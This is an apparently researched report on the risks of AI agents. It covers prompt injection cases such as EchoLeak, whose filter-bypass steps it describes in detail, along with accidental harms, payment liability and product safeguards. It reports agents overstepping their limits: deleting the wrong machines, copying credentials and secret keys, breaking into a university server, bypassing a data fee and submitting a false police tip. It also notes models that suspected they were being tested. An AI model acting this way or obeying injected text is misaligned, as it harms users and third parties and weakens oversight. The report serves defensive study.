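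A malicious connector, such as a hostile MCP server, can attack more directly. Agents learn what a tool does from a short written description, which the harness passes to the model along with the user's request. Chu reports that a hostile server can hide instructions in these descriptions to steal data, and that the agent cannot tell the server from a legitimate provider.

Willison argues that the model's vendor can do little to protect users who assemble such combinations themselves. But combinations within a single vendor's product can fail too. In January 2026, researchers disclosed an attack that made ChatGPT send out sensitive data from connected services without the user clicking anything. *ZombieAgent*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, calls the incident a breach, although it describes a technique disclosed by researchers.

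### Documented cases in deployed products

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attack pass several safeguards in a row. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attack began with one email to an employee, which contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions. It put sensitive details in the web address of an image in its answer, and the employee's software sent them to the attacker by automatically loading the image.

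Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the email read like a request to a human colleague and passed it. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, so the researchers routed the image request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

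The attack could expose anything Copilot could retrieve from the emails and files that employee could access. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and users did not need to take any action. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but their timeline records only researchers using it.

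It was not the first flaw of its kind. Willison's list of products open to similar theft starts with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes Google Bard, Slack and, in February 2025, OpenAI's Operator. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This stops the known attack, but the model remains just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions, so an attacker who finds another open channel can try again.

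In June 2026 the security company LayerX disclosed an attack on AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. In a demonstration, researchers got the browsers to leak login credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). They used fake games that an agent could win only by breaking its own safety rules (Harper, 2026, *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data*). Stolen credentials are worse than a stolen message because the thief can use them later without the agent. In September, other researchers showed that a single extension could hijack the AI features of five browser products, and some of their demonstrations reached files, sensors and browser data (The Hacker News, 2026, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants*).

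A real attack compromised the coding tool Cline. According to the AI Agent Knowledge Base, a wiki, an attacker put an injection in the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI-powered bot read while sorting incoming reports. This let the attacker obtain the credentials that Cline's developers used to publish their software and release a malicious version. The stolen data was the developers', but a malicious release endangers everyone who installs it.

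In the most recent case, a company injected prompts into its own customers' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported on 4 December that a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that ordinary queries returned instructions for the AI agent running them. The instructions were to provide the user's login name, email and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The developer's checks indicated that the responses came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers, though another user could not reproduce them.

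Alibaba Cloud described the responses as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer send such messages as prompts. The developer handed over nothing, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had complied. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data. A user who limited an agent to trusted sources would probably have trusted Alibaba Cloud, since it was their paid supplier.

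### The evidence of harm at scale

None of these cases involves documented theft from large numbers of users, and none comes near the losses defined as severe in OpenAI's frameworks. As of early December 2026, the published record consists mainly of flaws that researchers found and hostile text that may never have fooled an agent.

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injections. They used Google's Gemini model to sort the results and then checked them by hand. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, or attempts to make AI assistants promote a business. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to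 work. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Other companies found more purposeful activity. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint researchers saw the same injection templates on several sites, which suggested organised tools, although neither they nor Google found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found malicious websites with hidden text intended to cause unauthorised transactions and leaks of sensitive information, and concluded that attackers were actively using the technique. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler found sites designed to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These findings show that people are attempting such attacks, but not that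 any agent obeyed the injected instructions.

Incident databases can make the record look worse than it is. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) classifies now-patched flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce as an incident in which someone actually took data. But the entry's text is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence that a criminal, rather than a researcher testing the products, took anything.

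The lack of documented mass theft is only modestly reassuring, because victims may not notice a successful attack. Google's scan of a web archive also left out most social media and all private email, the route that EchoLeak used. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. According to David C, SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

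## Unintended actions and purchases without an attacker

An agent can delete a folder, expose a password or overpay for groceries even when every page and email it reads is harmless. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed evidence of such errors, most of it from tests and from their own employees' use of agents. The errors have four main causes, and a more capable model doesn't reduce all four equally.

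### Four causes of harm

The simplest cause is a misread request. An agent told to "cancel Thursday's meeting" may cancel the whole weekly series when the user meant only one meeting. An agent can also misjudge how much a request allows it to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), misbehaviour in coding agents generally comes from a mix of eagerness to finish and reading instructions too permissively, treating anything the user has not clearly forbidden as allowed.

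An agent may also understand the request but misread the screen or the data. A booking agent that works from screenshots might mistake the price per night for the price of the whole stay. In a terminal, an agent can be wrong about which files a command will affect. GPT-5.6 erased some users' home directories, which hold their personal files, through a mistake of this kind. The Decoder reports that the model tried to overwrite the variable `$HOME` while handling a temporary directory and accidentally wiped the real home directory. On most systems `$HOME` holds the home directory's location, so if its value hasn't changed, a command meant to clean up a temporary directory can delete everything in the home directory.

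OpenAI confirmed "a handful" of these deletions after two developers complained publicly that they had permanently lost files. The deletions happened when users had turned on full access mode and ran the model without a sandbox. OpenAI called the deletions an honest mistake, but said they should not happen even in that mode.

Gaps in the instructions cause a third kind of error. No request covers every detail, and an agent that asked about all of them would be useless, so it has to guess some. Most guesses are harmless, but in one case at OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the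 machines might be lost.

The last cause is that an agent blocked by a restriction, such as a login page, a refused permission or a fee, finds another way to finish the job. In a second case at OpenAI, a remote job could not read its files in cloud storage. Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials, copied an access token to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running, but had not mentioned moving credentials between machines.

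Real cases often combine these causes. When Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, it guessed at information it lacked and also continued when a missing name should have made it stop.

### Capability and persistence

Models should make fewer reading errors as they get better at language and images. OpenAI's evidence partly supports this. In one of its tests, a coding agent has to complete a hard task without overwriting changes that testers made in the workspace to simulate the user's own work. The larger GPT-5.6 models generally did better than the smaller ones, but Sol was slightly worse than the older GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites.

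A model's ability helps less when the user's instructions leave out a detail. A strong model can infer that someone who always books an aisle seat wants another, but it cannot infer a preference the user has never revealed. It has to recognise that the missing detail matters and ask the user.

Persistence may get worse as models become more capable, because they can find more ways around an obstacle and keep trying for longer. OpenAI looked for this by simulating how its coding agents are used inside the company. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each given the opening parts of real sessions and produced the next turn, with another model simulating the tools' responses. A monitoring model graded each turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or uploading private material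 to an unapproved service. Severity 4 applies only if the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored staff use of Sol. It suspects that the increase is partly due to Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, where the model works longest on a problem. System prompts that stress persistence could strengthen the effect. OpenAI saw no severity 4 actions from Sol and described the absolute rates as low.

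The trend reversed with the next major model. OpenAI ran a similar simulation for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, about one per 740. In another test, agents ran into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, partway through office work. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built that test after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have been trained on it. Most of the test's scenarios were low-stakes.

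Two details weaken this good news. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. The gap in behavior between the models persisted, however, when OpenAI excluded those tasks. Monitors also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

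Anthropic's models improved comparably between generations. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model took destructive actions in 18–25% of coding tests where testers had already filled in part of the transcript, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission when pushed to pursue narrow goals in tests. Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions.

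Persistence therefore need not rise with capability, and training can reduce it sharply. A rate of one in 1,600 is low for one user, but if it held across a million tasks, it would produce over 600 actions that users would strongly object to. OpenAI warns that its figures describe internal use and do not directly measure safety for customers, whose tasks and settings differ.

### Real websites and a false police tip

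On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

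Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the most elaborate case, in which Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool hosted by a university and could not reach it. The model found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, and used it to get the script's own code. It then exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server.

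A later model, Claude Mythos 5, was helping an Anthropic researcher with an ordinary, legitimate statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the required fee. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence. In this one, a weaker model might have just reported that the data cost money.

In the best-known case, which had a different cause, Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention ordinary forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a tip form run by the Philadelphia police. It wrote that it might have information and that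 it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

Anthropic believes Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. If so, Claude wrote the tip because the rules listed several prohibited actions and it guessed that everything else was permitted. A person given the same instructions would have known without being told not to invent evidence about a murder.

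Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, more than ten weeks later. Bot Mutiny notes that the police heard about it on 7 October according to press reports, and on 8 October according to Anthropic. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

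Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins during cybersecurity tests. It thinks the behaviour in those break-ins is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That reassurance does not apply to the October cases, which involved web research and form-filling, tasks people ordinarily use agents for. In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough to prevent it.

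Anthropic took ten weeks to find the model's tip to the police, even though it controlled the test and had every reason to look for odd behaviour. The police had no way of knowing that a model had written the message. The delay is at least as informative as the tip, because a customer whose agent submits a form that nobody requested may never find out.

### How purchases go wrong

A purchase can fail because the item is wrong, the price is wrong or the buyer never approved it. Wrong items tend to come from misreading, as when an agent mistakes a child's size for an adult's, a refurbished phone for a new one, or a third-party seller's listing for the manufacturer's. The price is wrong when an agent compares search-page prices and misses charges added at checkout, such as delivery, a tip or a subscription that renews. Many shops select some of these by default, so an agent that accepts the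 form unchanged makes several small spending decisions for the user.

An agent can also fail by buying without permission, even if it buys the right thing at a good price. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery charges, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before completing a purchase. It treated a request to search as a request to buy, and it accepted a high total despite being asked for cheap eggs. An agent asked to find cheap flights could make the same mistake and spend a thousand dollars.

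OpenAI has since tested this hazard more systematically. For Astra's release, it put agents in realistic workplace software for email, browsing, sales and project management, with ambiguous instructions and items that were easy to confuse. Every task could be completed safely. Without a written policy on when to seek confirmation, every model's most common failure was making unauthorised transactions. The rates were 38.0% for Sol, 24.6% for the smaller Terra and 6.8% for Astra. Terra did better than the more capable Sol, which is another sign that capability alone does not keep an agent within its authority. With the confirmation policy, which users get by default, the rates were 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra.

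OpenAI made these scenarios deliberately difficult, so the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary shopping tasks go wrong. In these tests, the models handled spending less reliably than deletion; Astra took no destructive actions. One likely reason is that deletion looks dangerous in almost any context, whereas a purchase is often what the user wants, and only the details make it wrong.

### What payment protocols record

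Online merchants and banks assume that whoever clicked the buy button meant to pay. That assumption doesn't hold when an agent makes the purchase, so payment companies have developed protocols that record what the user authorised. Google announced one of the most explicit, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records. Anyone can check the signature against the signer's public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the record has changed.

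Suppose a user asks an agent for white running shoes and stays to watch. The agent records the request in an intent mandate. When it finds a pair, the merchant prepares and signs a cart listing the exact shoes and the total price. The user reviews the cart and signs it too, typically by unlocking a key on a phone, which produces a cart mandate. A third record, the payment mandate, shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

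The user may instead want the agent to act later, for instance to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The user then signs an intent mandate in advance, with a price limit, a time period and other conditions. The agent completes the purchase alone, and only the agent signs the final cart on the user's behalf.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe took a different approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025. It lets an agent pay with a token that works only at one merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The agent can still buy the wrong item within those limits.

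These records would settle some disputes quickly. If Operator had needed a cart mandate to buy the eggs, it could not have produced one, because Fowler never saw the cart. If a merchant raised the price after the user signed, the signature would no longer match. If an agent exceeded a signed limit of $100, the bank could see that from the mandate.

A signed mandate cannot establish what the user meant. It shows only that someone used a particular key to approve a particular text. If the agent misread a loose conversation when it wrote that text, and the user tapped "approve" after a glance, the mandate records the misreading with the user's signature on it. The user is then worse off than with no record, because the merchant can point to written consent.

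Delegated purchases make the problem harder. In the request "A quiet hotel near the station, under $200", a computer can check the price exactly, but not "quiet" or "near". If the agent books a $190 room above a nightclub, the mandate will look satisfied because the price is within the limit. The protocol also cannot distinguish an honest choice from one caused by hidden instructions on a hotel's web page, as long as the result falls within what the user signed.

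### Who bears the loss

The user pays first, because the purchase is charged to the user's account or card. The cheapest remedy is often a return, where the merchant loses the sale and perhaps the shipping cost. If the merchant refuses, the user may ask the bank or card issuer to reverse the payment, and the outcome depends largely on whether the law treats the payment as unauthorised.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and a rule called Regulation E govern debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A consumer whose debit card is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. Reporting later can raise the limit to $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank sending that statement, they may have to bear all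 the further losses that a timely report would have prevented.

These limits protect consumers only against unauthorised transfers. Regulation E defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that do not benefit the consumer. It excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the rule's official commentary, the consumer is therefore fully liable if a relative or co-worker with such access spends more than the consumer allowed.

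A shopping agent that goes beyond its instructions is like a relative who has borrowed the user's card, because the user voluntarily gave it the means of payment. By that analogy, the agent's purchase is probably not unauthorised, even if the user never approved the specific item.

The analogy is imperfect because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could argue that the agent is a tool, so the consumer initiated the transfer, as if by clicking the wrong button. It could also argue that the developer, which is an organisation, received the card details from the consumer and therefore falls under the exclusion. Either argument, if accepted, would defeat the consumer's claim. A consumer who ate the eggs would also have received a benefit, which would further weaken the claim.

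The user has a stronger case if an attacker hijacked the agent. The commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when the person who made it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. But a thief who plants an instruction on a web page may never obtain the card number, only trick software that already has it, and a bank could argue that this case is different. Who bears the loss could therefore depend on whether the agent erred by itself or followed an attacker's instruction, which the user may be unable to prove.

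Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The definition of unauthorised use is narrower than the one for debit cards in one respect, because the person who used the card must have lacked apparent as well as actual authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for the cardholder. Saving a card in an agent's wallet may well create apparent authority, but state law decides the question. A cardholder can separately dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that differ from what the merchant agreed to deliver. This does not help if the agent ordered the wrong shoes and the merchant delivered them as ordered.

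Contract law supports the same conclusion. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars voiding a contract merely because software helped form it, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. A merchant that received a valid order has a good argument for keeping the money.

If the bank accepts that an online card payment was fraudulent, the merchant generally bears the loss under card network rules. The card issuer usually bears it instead if the cardholder's identity was checked through an approved method. A signed mandate might eventually serve the same purpose as that check, but the networks would have to write this into their rules, since a protocol by itself does not assign liability.

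The developer is best able to prevent the error but is usually the last to pay for it. Neither regulation makes a company reimburse a user merely because its software made a mistake. A developer takes on a bank's duties under Regulation E if it holds the consumer's account, or if it issues a means of access and agrees to carry out transfers, but most agents use cards that someone else issued. Otherwise, the user has to rely on a goodwill refund or a legal claim against the developer, and few people would sue over an amount as small as $31.

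### Size and reversibility

The seriousness of these errors depends on how much damage they do and whether anyone can undo it. The amount of damage does not determine whether it can be undone, as the cases above and a few similar ones illustrate.

| Harm | Likely size | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pair of shoes | Small | Usually, by returning them |
| Overpriced groceries | Small | Only if the shop or developer offers a refund |
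| Non-refundable flight on the wrong date | Moderate to large | Often only in part |
| Wiped home directory | Large for the owner | Only from a backup |
| Copied access token | Depends on what it opens | The owner can cancel it, but cannot recall data already taken |
| False report to an authority | From nothing to a diverted investigation | The sender can retract it, but not the time others have spent |

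Chance has a large effect on how much harm these mistakes do. The false tip did little harm because a filter marked it as spam, and the overpriced eggs did little because eggs are cheap. Permissions have a more predictable effect. Inside a sandbox, the mistaken `$HOME` command could have deleted far less.

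## How product safeguards work and where they fail

A sandbox limits the damage from a mistaken command, but developers try to stop most bad actions earlier. In a typical agent product, text from a web page or an email passes through a filter before it reaches a model trained to resist hostile instructions. The product may then check any action the model proposes against a second filter and a set of fixed limits, and ask the user to approve it. Trained models and filters are probabilistic safeguards, which usually work, but attackers can find exceptions. Fixed limits are deterministic, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model produces.

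### Training the model

Developers train agents on tasks in which a page or message contains an instruction that the user never gave, and reward them for continuing with the user's task. This training requires many realistic attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model that learns from its successes and failures. The attacker sends a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again.

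One attack found this way was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks from this system and released that version to all Atlas users.

An attack unlike those in training may still work, and OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Attackers have also begun to use social engineering. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a follow-up on a staff restructuring, claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation, and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the email worked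 half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

### Classifiers for content and actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that uses two classifiers to sort inputs into safe and unsafe, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains in detail. The first screens web pages, files and tool outputs before they enter the model's context. If a passage looks like an injection, the classifier adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request, but it leaves the passage in place, so the agent can still obey it.

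Content filters are bad at catching messages like the restructuring email. OpenAI compares detecting them to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The wording may be ordinary, and the filter may have no way to determine that the sender has no right to the data.

The second classifier screens actions. Claude Code lets the agent read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. Most other actions, including terminal commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, which could contain hostile text. If text on a web page causes the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives the command but no user message requesting it.

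The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block each action, and is told to block when in doubt. It then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the full process also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone.

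In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. People find this judgement hard too, and Anthropic has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes the problem without doing more harm than good.

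### Limits on reach

Fixed limits apply whether or not anyone recognises an attack. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it restricted the terminal's network access to downloads such as images and certain official datasets, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It also turned off ChatGPT's memory, so that an injected instruction could not extract data from it, and blocked some websites associated with illegal activity.

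Web addresses are harder to restrict, because a browsing agent has to request them constantly and each one can carry stolen data. Even if the agent can only visit a list of trusted sites, a request to one of them can end at the attacker's server, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. The EchoLeak attack similarly sent data through an approved Microsoft service.

OpenAI checks the exact address of a link before its agent loads it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate program, with no access to users' conversations, crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. An address already in that index is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, so the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to look for another page or the user gets a warning. The check prevents addresses from leaking data without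 the user noticing, but a page at a well-known address can still contain hostile instructions.

OpenAI's strictest limits are in Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. In this mode, browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode protects people who want an agent largely by removing the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Agent Mode among the features a user loses, along with live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, live connectors and file downloads.

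Willison (2026) approved of Lockdown Mode's design because it doesn't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also fool, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI says most users do not need Lockdown Mode, and that some network features carry risks which the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. It labels those features "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them.

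### Confirmation and approval fatigue

A product may ask the user to confirm an action that is permitted but consequential. ChatGPT agent relies on its model to do this, which OpenAI trained to pause before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. If the model fails to pause, the user isn't asked, and the agent can make an unwanted purchase, such as $31 eggs. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks for approval before the agent runs commands or modifies files, regardless of how the model judges the action. This is more dependable, but the user has to answer many more requests.

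Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, since most requests are harmless and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, described below, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

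A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with repeated prompts training people to stop reading.

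The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had an interest in promoting its replacement for prompts. Neither point easily explains why detection fell as the prompts accumulated. The results may not apply to shopping, however, because a buyer can usually tell whether the shoes are the right ones, while a terminal command can be hard to interpret.

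How an agent asks for approval also seems to matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they worry about safety. Still, people evidently read the plans, and a developer who wants users to make real decisions might ask them fewer, broader questions.

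Many users avoid the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some terminal commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do nearly anything by writing a program in the Python language. Strict prompts can therefore leave a user with less protection than milder ones the user would have left on.

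The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts users click through may create a false impression of oversight. These prompts also shift responsibility to the user, as does a payment mandate signed in haste.

### Automatic reviewers

In 2026 both companies began to replace routine approval prompts with a second AI system. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any action it tries to take outside, considering the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and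 stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that they do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. According to OpenAI, Auto-review does not run for routine actions that the sandbox already allows, so it would not stop an agent from ruining files it has permission to edit.

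Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In 800 sessions it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only six sessions the tester stopped one that the classifier had allowed. Subtracting those six from the sessions where the classifier missed the command leaves 110, about one in ten, where both missed it.

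Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

These comparisons are with a typical, inattentive user. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Automatic review also concentrates the risk, because an attacker who finds wording that gets past a shared classifier can use it against every user until the developer responds, whereas tired users reviewing actions themselves make somewhat different mistakes.

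### Supervised modes and patching

Some products require the user to be present throughout a sensitive task. ChatGPT agent launched with Watch Mode, which switches on when the agent uses its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account. The agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This stops a hijacked agent from emptying a mailbox while the user is away, but only if the product recognises the site as sensitive.

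Watch Mode can detect whether a user is present, but not whether the user is paying attention or would understand what is happening. OpenAI also offered it in Atlas. Fortune (2025) reported that one user soon showed how buttons with hidden "copy to clipboard" actions could exploit that browser. A person watching the screen might see only an ordinary click. Supervision also takes up time the agent was supposed to save, and it is poorly suited to always-on agents such as OpenAI's dots.

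After release, developers look for attacks that got through. OpenAI can update ChatGPT agent's monitors quickly when it learns of a new technique. For Atlas, OpenAI also feeds real-world attacks to its automated attacker, imitates them, and uses the results to retrain the model and adjust the other safeguards. Patching protects later users but can't undo harm already done, such as the sending of a victim's email. It also depends on someone noticing the problem, and Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the false police tip.

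### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Developers can also build an agent on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turned Willison's three conditions for data theft into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change something or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's, so an agent that lacks it also cannot delete a mailbox or buy anything. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads the open web and holds a traveller's private details, so it may book or pay only after the user confirms, and it may open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, never one it has put together itself. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely if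 it runs in a browser with no saved logins. An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a session, for example by researching on the web first and losing its outside connection before it opens private files.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. Many useful tasks need all three, which leaves the decision to a user who may approve without reading. Meta mentions this weakness. The rule also doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes. A coding agent that reads only trusted material can have sensitive access and make changes without breaking the rule, and it can still delete the wrong virtual machines.

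CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further by separating the component that plans from the one that reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks for meeting notes to be summarised and emailed to a named colleague. A planning model receives only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program to fetch the notes, have them summarised and email the summary. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. The interpreter that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and checks security policies before every tool call.

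If the notes contain an instruction to forward the whole drive to a stranger, it may cause the quarantined model to return a bad summary. But the program has no step that forwards the drive, and nothing in the notes can add one. The policies cover a subtler attack, in which hostile text changes a value the program uses, such as a recipient's address. For example, a policy can forbid emailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

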